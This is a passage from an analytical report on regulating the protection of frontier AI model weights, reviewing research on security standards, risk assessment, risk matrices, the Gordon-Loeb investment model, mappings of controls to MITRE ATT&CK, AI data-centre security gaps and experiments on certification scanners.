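If E(*M*) is greater than *C* and *M* turns out positive, the firm will plan and act without any law. If E(*M*) is less than *C* but *M* would turn out positive, the law only has to make the firm plan, since it will then want to act. Massachusetts relied on this when it required users of toxic chemicals to study how to use less, without requiring them to follow their own plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they identified. But if *M* is negative, the firm won't carry out even a good plan unless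 someone forces it to. The stronger protections for model weights probably fall into this last case, since they slow down research and most of their benefit goes to outsiders.

Forcing firms to act on what they find gives them a reason not to investigate. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, so a study is worth up to $100,000 to it. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a measure that would help the public but cost the firm $2 million, and the regulator would then impose that measure, the study's expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm would prefer not to do it. A developer that must obey its own security framework has a similar reason not to investigate how easily someone could bribe its staff.

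They answer that the regulator must be able to judge firms' plans as well as whether firms carry them out. Otherwise firms will tend to choose whatever plans are cheapest for them. A vague framework seems to be enough to satisfy California's law, which would leave firms free to do this.

### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places requirements for frontier AI in general on a spectrum from broad principles ("AI systems should be safe and secure") to specific rules, such as a duty to test models with a named procedure. Rules make it clear to developers what is required and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who is unsure what behaviour would help, though they cost more to enforce and leave developers less certain about what they must do.

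"From Principles to Rules" recommends starting mostly with principles, with regulators and third parties closely watching how developers apply them. Meanwhile, governments should urgently build up their own expertise, and the rules should probably become more specific over time. Close oversight is essential because developers can ignore principles that nobody checks, and US state laws have so far given developers more freedom than supervision.

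Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to invent better ones but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. They add that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules.

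Several of the assumptions in Schuett and colleagues' argument are weaker for the theft of weights than for AI risk as a whole. Nobody has much experience of stopping a model from helping with a biological weapon, but companies have guarded valuable files for decades, encryption and access reviews are established practices, and RAND has catalogued ways to steal model weights. Governments also know things that developers do not, because their intelligence agencies study the most dangerous attackers and sometimes are such attackers themselves. NIST has been writing detailed security controls for years. The assumptions look stronger at the top of RAND's scale, where securing chips and vetting staff are still unsolved problems. Their argument therefore supports specific rules now for ordinary protections, and principles with close supervision for extreme ones. Schuett and colleagues accept that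 some requirements could already be rules.

### The case against lists

The theory so far assumes that someone knows which controls belong on a list, which Siponen (2003) doubts in *Information Security Management Standards*. He examined three standards, including BS7799, the British forerunner of ISO 27001, and found that all three based their advice on what organisations already did or what experts agreed on. A control's wide use does not show that it works or that other companies should adopt it.

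His example is a firewall. Suppose a company installs one and break-ins fall by 55%. The firewall may have caused the drop, but staff may also have become more watchful because someone was measuring, or the period may have been quiet. Even if the firewall did work there, it might not work elsewhere. The 1993 edition of BS7799 nevertheless presented its key controls as applying to every organisation, whether it had two computers or many thousands. The observations behind the standards' advice were never published, so nobody else could check them. Siponen and Willison, in *Information security management standards*, later repeated the complaint that such guidelines are too generic and neglect differences between organisations.

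An attacker can also read the list. Someone who knows which standard a company follows, and what that standard covers badly, can infer where the company is weak, which Siponen calls the inference problem. If a government requires all frontier developers to use one list, they all share its gaps, and a spy agency that develops a method to exploit one can use it against each of them. Researchers have since measured such gaps by comparing standards with known attacks.

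Siponen's best-known objection is the title of a later article, *Information Security Standards Focus on the Existence of Process, Not Its Content*. A company can have every process a standard prescribes and still not achieve what the processes are for. For example, it may hold an access review every six months in which a manager approves 400 names in ten minutes. The criticism applies at least as strongly to ISO 27001, which mostly requires processes, as to the checklists it is often aimed at.

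Lists also go out of date, and they can discourage improvement. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a firm required to use a particular technology has little reason to look for a better one. An engineer who spends a week collecting audit evidence that old controls exist cannot spend that week looking for new weaknesses, and managers praised for clean reports will learn to put the visible controls first. The incentive is clear, but it would take statistics to show how many companies behave this way.

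Defenders of standards can answer much of this criticism. von Solms (1999), in *Information security management*, argues that one company's security affects its business partners, who must therefore demand an acceptable level from one another. To do that, they need a common standard, even an imperfect one. Differences between organisations are also a weaker objection when a few similar companies are protecting the same kind of file. And a control without a published trial may still have a well-understood mechanism. We know without surveying companies that a thief cannot use an encrypted file without the key, though research might well show how often thieves also get the key.

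A regulator can address the inference problem by treating the list as a minimum and letting each developer add protections that it keeps secret. Siponen wants the people who write standards to test the controls openly and say for which organisations the results hold. He does not propose abolishing standards.

### The case against risk assessment

Donn Parker, author of *Fighting Computer Crime*, attacked the risk-based approach. He argued that nobody can measure the risk of a rare, deliberate attack, because it depends on the skills and motives of unknown enemies, who may know of weaknesses that the defenders don't. Victims keep their losses confidential, so there is too little data to learn from. Enemies who fail at one weakness try another, so a company that reduces one risk may unknowingly increase a second. He also thought that small causes could have enormous effects, and cited the collapse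 of Barings Bank after a single branch failed to separate duties.

Parker's argument about managers matters more for regulation. Managers accept risks every day, and Parker believed that they too readily accept a security weakness once security staff describe it as a risk. A blog post that quotes him, *Risk-Based Security is the Emperor's New Clothes* (2006), instead argues that managers accept the risk because they cannot imagine what an incident would be like. If so, a vivid account of past thefts might help more than a new kind of standard.

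Parker wanted companies to show diligence instead, by obeying the law, using well-known good controls and doing better than comparable organisations. This avoids estimating probabilities, but it brings back the inference problem that Siponen identified, because a company that measures itself against its peers depends on the peers being right. Siponen illustrated the problem with Parker's earlier advice on baseline controls.

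In the Brookings Institution's *Bound to Fail* (2013), Ralph Langner, who helped work out what the Stuxnet computer worm was for, and Perry Pederson made a similar case about power stations and other critical infrastructure. They were responding to an American plan for a voluntary framework based on risk management. They argued that a sound risk assessment would need a complete account of the system's weaknesses, its potential attackers and the costs of an attack, and that an error in any of these could make the result grossly wrong. Two analysts who assess the same plant often disagree. Most importantly, a future attack is always hypothetical while the cost of preventing it is real, so a company that reasons as a business can always find grounds to dismiss the risk.

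They preferred clear guidelines set by policy, beginning with new facilities. One of their reasons was that industrial control systems are much simpler than office computer networks and change much less, so engineers can remove the weaknesses. This reason does not apply to a frontier developer's research network, which is complex and changes often. It applies better to a sealed enclave that only stores and runs finished models, which a developer can design from scratch.

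The most detailed reply came from a doctoral researcher in a blog post, *Mr Langner is wrong. Risk management isn't 'bound to fail'* (2013). He agreed that risk management, as NIST's publications then described it, had no evidence of success. But he said that no other comprehensive approach had substantial evidence either, so this could not count against risk management alone. He also argued that not knowing everything about future attacks doesn't mean knowing nothing. Experts can learn to give well-calibrated estimates, and repeated assessments can improve as evidence arrives. This is persuasive for common attacks, where experts soon find out whether their estimates were good, but less so for the theft of weights by a state, where they may never find out.

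Bruce Schneier, a security writer, gives a more basic defence of risk management in *Does Risk Management Make Sense?* (2008). For him, it means consciously weighing the costs and benefits of a security decision instead of trusting one's gut. Anyone who writes a control list has to weigh them too. Someone who requires background checks but not windowless rooms has decided which risks are worth paying to reduce, but the people who use the list can't see the reasoning.

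### What risk matrices get wrong

Many organisations make such decisions with a risk matrix, a table that sorts hazards by how often they happen and how bad they are, and gives each cell a priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can land in the same cell, and two users can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

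A risk matrix can be worse than guessing. In a simple example, frequency and severity each range from 0 to 1, any score above 0.5 is "high", and risk is frequency multiplied by severity. More severe events are rarer, so the two scores always add up to 0.75. A hazard with frequency 0.6 and severity 0.15 has a risk of 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium because one score is high. A hazard with frequency 0.4 and severity 0.35 has a larger risk, 0.14, but the matrix rates it low because neither score is high. Every medium-rated hazard in this example has a smaller risk than every low-rated one, so anyone who used the matrix to choose between them would always treat the smaller risk first.

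Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The matrix still ranked the medium risks above the low ones, but its low category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. It ranked smaller risks above larger ones only when the researchers added four artificial infections that fitted the pattern of the real ones. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them, and that they should not be abandoned entirely.

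The Canadian researchers' reassuring findings about risk matrices apply poorly to model weights. They had infection rates for blood donors or the general population, and a virus does not change its behaviour in response to a risk assessment, as a thief can. A developer has to guess how often theft will occur, and theft by a state is the kind of rare, severe event that matrices rate badly. ISO 27001 does not require a matrix, but a company that must combine likelihood and consequence into a level of risk will often draw one.

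Any formula that multiplies attempts by chances of success can misstate the risk when attackers can see the defences. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticised a formula of this kind that American officials used to set priorities for protection against terrorism. Suppose a door is unlocked on half of all nights and a burglar comes on half of all nights. Multiplying the averages gives a burglary on one night in four. But if the burglar watches the house and comes only when the door is unlocked, the true figure is one night in two.

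### What a company will spend on its own account

According to economic theory, even a developer that could estimate every risk perfectly would accept more risk than the public would like. The usual starting point is Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002).

A company has information whose loss would cost it *L*. Without further spending, the chance of a breach is *v*, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* on security lowers that chance, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The company should spend until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

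In one version of the model, every dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so that the chance of a breach after spending *z* is *v*e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. The company's total cost is *v*e^(−*kz*)*L* + *z*. This is lowest at

*z*\* = ln(*kvL*) / *k*,

provided that *kvL* is above 1. If it is lower, security is such poor value that the company should spend nothing. Dividing *z*\* by the expected loss *vL* gives ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* stands for *kvL*. That fraction is greatest when *x* equals e, about 2.718, and its value there is 1/e, or roughly 37%. However the numbers fall, the company should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss.

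The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), at the University of Maryland, summarised the result as a general rule for companies, but it depends on the shape of the curve. Jan Willemson challenged the 37% figure at a 2006 workshop, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006). The bound can fail when a protection does nothing until it is complete. If an isolated network costs $90 million, removes an expected loss of $100 million, and does nothing when half built, the company should spend 90% of its expected loss. Several of the strongest protections for weights are all-or-nothing in this way.

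The model also assumes that the company knows *v*, *L* and the effect of its spending, which Parker would deny. It assumes that attackers do not respond to the defences, and it treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $100 million, although a $10 billion loss might destroy the company.

For regulation, the model's most important assumption is that *L* includes only the company's own losses. Suppose a hypothetical developer has a 20% chance of theft each year, a theft would cost it $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and every $20 million spent on security halves the chance. By the formula, the developer should spend about $56 million, which leaves a 2.9% chance of theft. If it had to count all $10 billion, it should spend about $122 million, and the chance would fall to 0.3%. In this version of the model the remaining chance is always 1/(*kL*), so a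 company that bears a tenth of the damage will accept ten times the risk that society would.

*Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to include losses that fall on others. If the 37% rule holds for the combined loss, the ceiling on worthwhile spending rises by 37% of the expected loss to others.

The developer in the example has not cheated or miscalculated, and it could pass an ISO 27001 audit. Better data and methods might reduce the faults that Parker and Cox identify, but they would not close this gap. A regulator could require the assessment to count losses to the public, as American federal agencies must, or make the developer liable for them. It could also set the acceptable level of risk itself, or require the controls that a company bearing the full loss would have chosen. This last option provides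 the strongest theoretical argument for a mandatory list, but the argument holds only if the controls on the list are well chosen.

### Twenty ways in

Suppose they choose almost well, and a developer faces 20 attack vectors, each with a 5% chance of success in a year. If the vectors are independent, the chance that none succeeds is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 64%.

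The government now requires a list of controls that covers 18 of the vectors and cuts the chance of a breach through each of them to 0.5%. The other two stay at 5%. The chance of at least one breach becomes 1 − 0.995¹⁸ × 0.95², or 18%. That is a great improvement despite the two gaps, which account for more than half of the remaining risk.

The attackers then adapt by shifting their effort from the 18 protected vectors to the two open ones, which raises the chance of a breach through each open vector to 30%. Even if each protected vector stays at 0.5%, the overall chance of a breach climbs back to 55%. Perfecting the 18 existing controls would lower it only to 51%, while extending the list to the two open vectors, with equally good controls, would lower it to under 10%.

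The example does not favour risk-based frameworks, because the figures would be identical if a developer's own assessment had left the same two vectors untreated. Gaps in a published list are easier for outsiders to find, and every developer that follows the list shares them. A private assessment is harder for outsiders to read but may well leave more gaps.

All these figures assume that the vectors succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful. If all 20 succeeded or failed together, perhaps because they relied on the same careless administrator, the chance of a breach without controls would be 5%, not 64%. If no two could succeed in the same year, it would be 100%. Real attacks also chain vectors together. A thief may need a stolen password to get in and an unwatched connection to get the weights out, so a control on the connection can also protect against password theft that the list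 doesn't cover.

The most important problem with assuming that vectors are independent is that it ignores the attacker. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody capable tries to steal the weights, and in the tenth a state agency tries every vector, with a 50% chance of success on each. Each vector still has a 5% chance of success in an average year, but the yearly chance of a breach is now only about 10%, because almost all the risk falls in the tenth year. The list again cuts the chance of success on 18 vectors to a tenth of what it was and leaves two unchanged. In the tenth year, the agency then has a 50% chance on each of those two and a 5% chance on each of the others, so it gets in about 90% of the time. The list therefore reduces the yearly chance of a breach only from 10% to 9%, whereas in the first calculation it cut the risk from 64% to 18% with the same average chance of success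 on each vector.

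## Comparing standards on paper with known attacks

The two open vectors in that example are imaginary. To look for real ones, researchers assume that an organisation follows a published standard perfectly, then ask what an attacker could still do. Any opening they find then comes from the standard itself rather than from a failure to implement it. Researchers have done this either by reading a standard line by line for faults or by matching its controls to a catalogue of known attack methods.

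### Three American standards, line by line

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examines three standards that affect almost everyone in the United States. IRS Publication 1075 protects the tax records that government agencies receive from the IRS. PCI DSS version 3.2 protects payment card data. NERC CIP 007-6 covers the computer systems that run large power networks, and a violation can cost an operator up to $1 million a day.

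Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in security, each read the tax standard alone and noted every phrase that could lead to poor security if someone followed it to the letter. They then compared notes and dropped any issue they could not all agree on. Smaller groups read the other two standards. Agreement was high for each standard, at about 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

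The researchers read the documents as checklists. NIST says compliance programmes were never meant to work that way, but all four outside experts the researchers later consulted had seen auditors go through a standard line by line.

| Standard | Controls | Issues | High or extremely high risk | Shown to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
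| PCI DSS 3.2 | 851 | 46 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Stevens and colleagues rank the power standard as the strongest of the three and the tax standard as the weakest. The power standard does have the fewest issues and the tax standard the most, but the power standard is also much the shortest. Both have about one issue for every four controls, while PCI DSS has one for every 18. These rates depend on how finely each document divides its text into controls, so neither the totals nor the rates show which standard is best.

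The researchers sorted the 148 issues by cause. In 45 cases, following the text would create the conditions for a breach. The tax standard, for instance, lets technicians restore a system from a backup without checking whether the attacker had infected the backup. Another 76 issues involve processes that lack details needed for security. PCI DSS, for example, has assessors look for improperly stored card data on only a sample of a company's systems, although software could easily search them all. Another 24 involve ambiguous wording. PCI DSS requires a company to fix the weaknesses found in a simulated attack, for example, but sets no deadline. The last three involve rules that nobody could enforce, such as requiring guards and badges in the homes of teleworkers.

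About two-thirds of the issues therefore involve vague rules. A company can comply with a vague rule whether or not it is secure, so these issues resemble weak controls more than coverage gaps. More exact wording would fix many of them, but it can also do harm. The tax standard required staff to change their passwords at fixed intervals, which encourages people to write them down near their desks. Without that rule, the agencies might have chosen a better password policy.

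The researchers graded each issue by combining its probability and severity in a risk matrix adapted from the US Army's. Cox's criticisms of risk matrices apply here, and the grading also looks inconsistent, so the grades deserve less trust than the list of issues. The paper grades the backup issue, with "likely" probability and "moderate" severity, as a high risk, but it grades other issues with the same two ratings as moderate risks.

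### What the experts made of it

The researchers took 49 of the issues to the four experts, favouring those they had graded most serious. Two experts worked for New York City's cyber command, one represented a member of the PCI council, and one had helped to write the NERC standards. Experts could confirm an issue if they had seen it cause problems or found it in a live system. They confirmed 36, called ten plausible and rejected three.

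Almost all the confirmations (35 of 36) concern the tax and card standards. The power expert confirmed only one of nine issues, noting that CIP 007-6 is one document in a set and that the others supply some of the missing protection, which the researchers had deliberately ignored. The New York and power experts also thought the problems were less likely to occur than the researchers did, while the card expert thought they were more severe. The confirmation rate is not a reliable estimate for standards in general, because it comes from four experts and a sample tilted towards the worst issues.

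Some of the rejections still support the researchers' findings. New York's experts dismissed a complaint about the names of taxpayers' relatives because the city encrypts whole tax records, and another about background checks because it gathers records from everywhere a candidate has lived or worked. Publication 1075 requires neither practice, so an agency that did only what it requires would still have both gaps. Many organisations do more than standards require. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) studies the measures that providers of essential services add to fill the gaps they see in mandatory standards. Assuming that an organisation complies perfectly and does nothing more is useful for finding faults in a standard, but it can make a typical company look less secure than it is.

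The power expert confirmed the issue with network activity logs. CIP 007-6 requires operators to keep them for 90 days, but a skilled intruder can stay in a network for years. A central log server would solve the problem, but operators are reluctant to install one, partly because it would be one more device for which a regulator could fine them. The expert added that NERC fines companies even for violations they report themselves, which discourages them from looking for weaknesses. Coglianese and Lazer predicted this effect on theoretical grounds. Frontier AI developers would need old logs more than most companies, since they may not discover a theft of weights until long afterwards.

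The researchers also tried to get the standards changed, and found that no standards body had a proper channel for reporting a fault in its text. They contacted the IRS nine times in three months and received only automated replies. US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, said its system for numbering vulnerabilities was for software. The PCI council's working group did respond, and the researchers heard that version 4 would extend the standard's protection beyond the part of the network that holds card data, as they had recommended, and that the group was considering their comments on ambiguous wording. The next revision of the power standard was years away.

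The researchers showed NIST that one chapter of the tax standard, which contains about half of that standard's issues, came from an old version of SP 800-53 that NIST had since updated twice. NIST offered to use the findings in later documents. Any law that copies NIST's controls for AI developers could become outdated, as that chapter did, unless someone is responsible for updating it.

### Matching controls to a catalogue of attacks

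A line-by-line audit can find only what its readers think of. The power expert raised problems that they had all missed. One was that smaller power stations have to follow fewer controls, so an attacker can use public information to find the least protected ones. The second method relies less on the readers' imagination. Since 2013, the American research organisation MITRE has compiled public reports of real attacks into a catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK. It groups attackers' techniques by tactic, such as getting into a network or getting data out of it. Researchers can check which controls in a standard address each technique.

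The Center for Internet Security (CIS) compared its own control list, the CIS Controls, with known attacks in what it calls the Community Defense Model. The list has 153 safeguards, and CIS recommends a cheaper, easier subset to every organisation as "essential cyber hygiene". According to version 2.0 of the model, the full list defends against 86% of the techniques and sub-techniques in ATT&CK, and the basic subset against 74%. CIS also listed the techniques used in each of five common types of attack, including ransomware, misuse by insiders and targeted intrusions. Across those five types, the figures are 91% and 77%.

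In those percentages, CIS counts a technique as defended against if a safeguard can either mitigate or detect it. A tool that might raise an alarm after an attacker has begun copying files therefore counts as much as one that keeps the attacker out. CIS also has an interest in the result, since it wrote both the list and the test.

Rahman and Williams (2022), in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, compared the controls in SP 800-53 with ATT&CK's attack techniques, using a mapping from a research centre linked to MITRE. Only 101 of the 298 controls address any technique, and 53 of the 188 techniques have no matching control. Many of these 53 are ways of exploring a network after breaking in, such as listing its files, which attackers often do with the computer's ordinary functions. Others, such as renting servers for an attack, happen outside the victim's reach.

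SP 800-53 thus covers 72% of the techniques, compared with 86% for a CIS list about half as long. These figures don't show that the CIS list is better, because the two studies used different units and the centre based its mapping on MITRE's mitigation advice, so techniques without such advice have no controls mapped to them. A control that addresses no technique may still be useful, either by supporting other controls or by guarding against something that ATT&CK does not list.

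The tactic most relevant to weight theft is exfiltration, or getting data out. SP 800-53 covers all nine exfiltration techniques, and one of its controls, system monitoring, covers all nine by itself. By this measure, a developer that only monitored its systems would be completely protected against the removal of its weights, so the measure must overstate protection.

Rahman and Williams state that their mapping does not record whether a control stops a technique fully or only partly, or whether it is sufficient without others. In their study, a control "mitigates" a technique if it can help an organisation detect the technique, protect against it, or respond to and recover from the damage. A company can recover from ransomware by restoring its files, but it cannot recover stolen weights, so a control that helps only with recovery adds to the score while doing almost nothing against weight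 theft. In the residual risk formula, a mapping identifies vectors for which a control might lower the chance of success, *s*(*v*), but does not measure the reduction.

Counting the techniques a standard covers can also mislead. Suppose an attack must pass through five stages, with ten known techniques at each. A standard that covers nine of the ten at every stage scores 90%, but an attacker can still get through by using the uncovered technique at each stage. A standard that covers all ten at one stage and nothing elsewhere scores only 20%, but it stops every known attack if its controls work. A mapping is still useful for finding techniques that no control addresses and for choosing where to start. Rahman and Williams found that 20 controls together address 134 of the 135 techniques that have any control, so a company with no controls could start with those 20. The remaining controls may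 still be needed in case one of the 20 fails.

### Attacks that nobody has reported

ATT&CK, which CIS (2020) described as a comprehensive list of the tactics that attackers use, can only cover attacks that somebody noticed and described in public. The techniques that a leading intelligence agency saves for its most valuable targets are the least likely to appear in it, and those are the ones a developer aiming for SL5 has to worry about.

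A standard's coverage of known attack techniques does not establish its coverage of unknown ones. Suppose attackers have one unreported technique for every technique in the catalogue. The CIS list's true coverage would be 86% if it handled the unreported techniques as well as the known ones, and 43% if it handled none of them. The published mapping is consistent with both figures. The lower one is plausible because people write controls in response to attacks they have heard of.

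Researchers could learn a little more by checking a standard as it stood in one year against techniques that MITRE added to ATT&CK later, which the standard's writers could not have known about. Rahman and Williams released their data and code so that others could repeat their analysis when ATT&CK changes, which would make this test fairly easy to run. The test would still cover only the attacks that eventually came to light.

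### Standards in an AI training centre

ATT&CK's techniques are not specific to AI data centers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, examines where the assumptions behind existing standards fail in these facilities. The standards it surveys include the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53, SP 800-171, NIST's AI risk framework, ISO 27001, SOC 2 (a kind of audit report common among cloud companies) and the Cloud Security Alliance's control lists. The analysis assumes a site with one owner and one user, used only to train frontier models and targeted by states and sophisticated insiders.

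It finds six main gaps, and the first is **internal network traffic**. Many defences monitor a network's boundary or divide its inside into segments with checkpoints between them. Training spreads one model over a great many chips, which must constantly exchange enormous amounts of data. The networks that join the chips have no points at which to inspect that traffic, so controls that rely on inspection cannot be used there.

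The management plane consists of the systems that administrators use to run the machines. Each server has a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, which can restart the server and change its firmware even when the main operating system is off. An intruder who takes over the management plane can spread across the whole cluster. The foundation recommends treating it as one of the most sensitive networks on the site.

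The third gap is in **hardware and firmware** (the software built into devices). AI chips, network cards and switches all run firmware that the developer has to trust. Few companies make this equipment, so a buyer has little power to demand better security.

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that a fault does not destroy weeks of work. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the weights at that moment, and the foundation finds that existing standards include too little on controlling access to checkpoints or detecting tampering. A company could guard the finished model carefully but keep a nearly identical checkpoint from a week earlier in ordinary storage.

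**Monitoring** tools designed for offices may not keep up with the volume of data in a training cluster. Responding to an alarm is also expensive. At a hypothetical running cost of $200,000 an hour, shutting down a cluster for a day to investigate would cost $4.8 million, so managers would want to be very sure that the alarm was real. These problems undermine the high scores in the ATT&CK mappings. System monitoring is mapped to 120 of the 188 techniques, more than any other control in SP 800-53, on the assumption that it can be done.

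The last gap is in physical security and protection against **emanations**, the faint signals from electronic equipment that a nearby spy may be able to read. Standards rarely require much protection against these signals except in buildings that hold government secrets. The SL5 draft, which calls for shielded rooms, is an exception.

The Foundation for American Innovation says the existing standards have proved effective in the settings they were designed for, which is a stronger claim than any comparison on paper can support. It also says many of their controls remain a basis for securing AI sites. It recommends starting from SP 800-53's high baseline and writing overlays that specify where the chip networks and management systems need something different. Without these overlays, developers must either treat a training centre like any other data centre or invent their own controls, and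 nobody can then compare one developer's security with another's.

This seems right for several of the gaps, because the general control often exists already. SP 800-53 has a control for firmware integrity, for example, and an overlay can add the missing guidance on how to apply it to an AI chip. But an overlay cannot create a fast enough monitoring tool or a second supplier of chips. For those gaps, a mandate would require something that developers cannot yet buy.

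In a NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) reach a similar view by comparing AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay. They say that established standards specifically for AI data centres are lacking, and they too single out firmware and management controllers. Because they include sites that serve customers and that several companies share, they find threats that cannot arise on the foundation's single-owner site. One customer might read data that another left in a chip's memory. Someone might also query a model a very large number of times and train an imitation on the answers, which bypasses every control on the weight files because the files never move.

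A developer that rents its computers, or that runs finished models for the public, therefore has security needs beyond the foundation's six gaps. Neither analysis deals properly with staff. Guo and Tomlinson leave personnel and physical security to separate work, and although the foundation counts insiders among the attackers, none of its six gaps concerns the vetting of employees. Both analyses are also expert judgements about where attacks could succeed, not measurements of how often they do.

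### Three documents that are not equivalent

Some guidance for AI developers does not address the differences between standards. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, adapt NIST's voluntary AI risk framework for companies that build the largest models. They recommend that developers set limits on the risk they will tolerate and check those limits before each major stage of development. For protecting weights, they seem to treat the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-172 and the high baseline of SP 800-53 as roughly equivalent.

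The Cybersecurity Framework lets each company decide how strong its protection should be, so a developer could follow it and still stop only amateurs. The high baseline does list controls, but it does not address insiders or advanced persistent threats. SP 800-172 is aimed at advanced persistent threats, but NIST wrote it as a supplement to SP 800-171, so a company that adopted it alone would lack the ordinary protections it builds on.

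A developer could sensibly use the framework to organise the work, the high baseline as a starting list of controls, and SP 800-172 to add protections against stronger attackers. If a regulator accepted any one of the three as proof of adequate security, most developers would have good reason to choose the framework, because it demands the least.

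## Experiments on security controls and on the auditors who certify them

Matching a control to an attack technique shows only that the control might help. Researchers have to try the attack to measure how much the control helps, and give certifiers a system with known faults to find out how reliable their certificates are, but few have done either.

### Five controls on four small networks

The best-known study of Cyber Essentials, the short British control list, relied on the researchers' judgement, though it is often quoted as if it were an experiment. In *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), Such, Vidler and colleagues randomly selected 200 software and hardware flaws from a public catalogue for 2013 and 2014, replacing any that did not suit the study. They then assessed whether the scheme's five controls would stop a remote attacker from exploiting each flaw with tools that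 anyone can download or buy. They judged that the controls would deal fully with 131 flaws, partly with 61 and not at all with eight.

The researchers interviewed four small firms (in finance, specialist science, web development and hotels), modelled their networks on paper and reasoned about each flaw, without carrying out any attacks. In a later article, *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, Such, Ciholas and colleagues explain that small firms cannot separate test systems from the ones they work on, so a live attack might have disrupted the business.

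The eight flaws that the controls did not stop were in products that no update could repair, so a firm could only stop using them. Of the 61 partly covered flaws, 59 needed a patch from the manufacturer. Cyber Essentials requires a firm to install patches promptly, but the firm stays exposed until the manufacturer releases one. For the other two, a firm that needed a vulnerable browser for its work could only block known malicious websites. The web developer, for example, had to test its pages in every major browser, so it was exposed to the flaws in all of them.

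Only 137 of the 200 flaws applied to at least one of the four firms. The controls fully mitigated 95 of these, partly mitigated 40 and did not mitigate two. The 2015 report counts full and partial mitigation together and states that the controls mitigated more than 99% of the flaws in the firms it studied. The UK government repeats the 99% figure in its evaluation of the scheme. A small firm worried about ordinary online crime might accept that figure, since each partly mitigated flaw is open only for a while. But this way of counting is misleading for model weights, because a thief needs to get in only once and a well-funded attacker can look for flaws that the manufacturer has not yet discovered.

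A sample of flaws also differs from a sample of attacks, because criminals do not pick flaws at random. They may use one convenient flaw thousands of times and ignore the rest. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) study attacks instead, reconstructing 45 breaches to look for points where a control could have protected the victim.

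The 2015 study can reveal coverage gaps for only one kind of attack. It leaves out insiders, people who deceive staff, attackers who are physically nearby and anyone targeting a particular firm, and therefore most of the people likely to steal model weights. It also assumes that firms follow the scheme almost perfectly, so it cannot detect controls that are weak or exist only on paper. This assumption matters a great deal because prompt patching, which helped against more of the flaws (87.5%) than any other control, was the least common security measure among the 17 firms that answered the researchers' survey. Little more than half had it in place.

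### A shop with 35 planted flaws

A certificate is supposed to show that a firm has the required controls. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested whether it does. They built an online shop with 35 planted flaws, nearly all of them breaches of PCI DSS, the card industry's control list, and asked commercial scanning services to certify it. These services probe a shop over the internet, so they could in principle detect 29 of the flaws. The other six concerned how the shop stored card details and passwords, which nobody can see from outside. Under the industry's rules, a shop must fix 26 of the 29 detectable flaws before it passes.

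After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the service told them to fix and then applied again. All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

| Service | Price | Approved by the PCI council | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
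| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

Services 1 and 4 gave identical results because they used the same scanning system, so the experiment tested five distinct systems. The cheapest approved service left fewer flaws than the most expensive one, so a higher price did not reliably mean a stricter scan.

Some flaws survived because the scanners missed them. Even the best service certified a shop whose login form let an attacker send commands to the database. The services also detected some flaws but let them pass. The industry's guidelines treat a database open to the internet as an automatic failure, yet only two of the six services insisted that the shop close its database, though all six had noticed it was open.

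Rahaman and colleagues point out that the shop pays for the scan, so a strict service may lose customers to a lenient one. *Security Experts*, a 2007 report in the trade publication eWEEK, quotes the technology chief of an approved scanning company, who said customers disputed the severity of flaws because they needed to pass. He said his company sent them to a competitor that it thought would pass them. This is one man's account, and he had a rival product to sell, but it fits the experiment's results from 12 years later.

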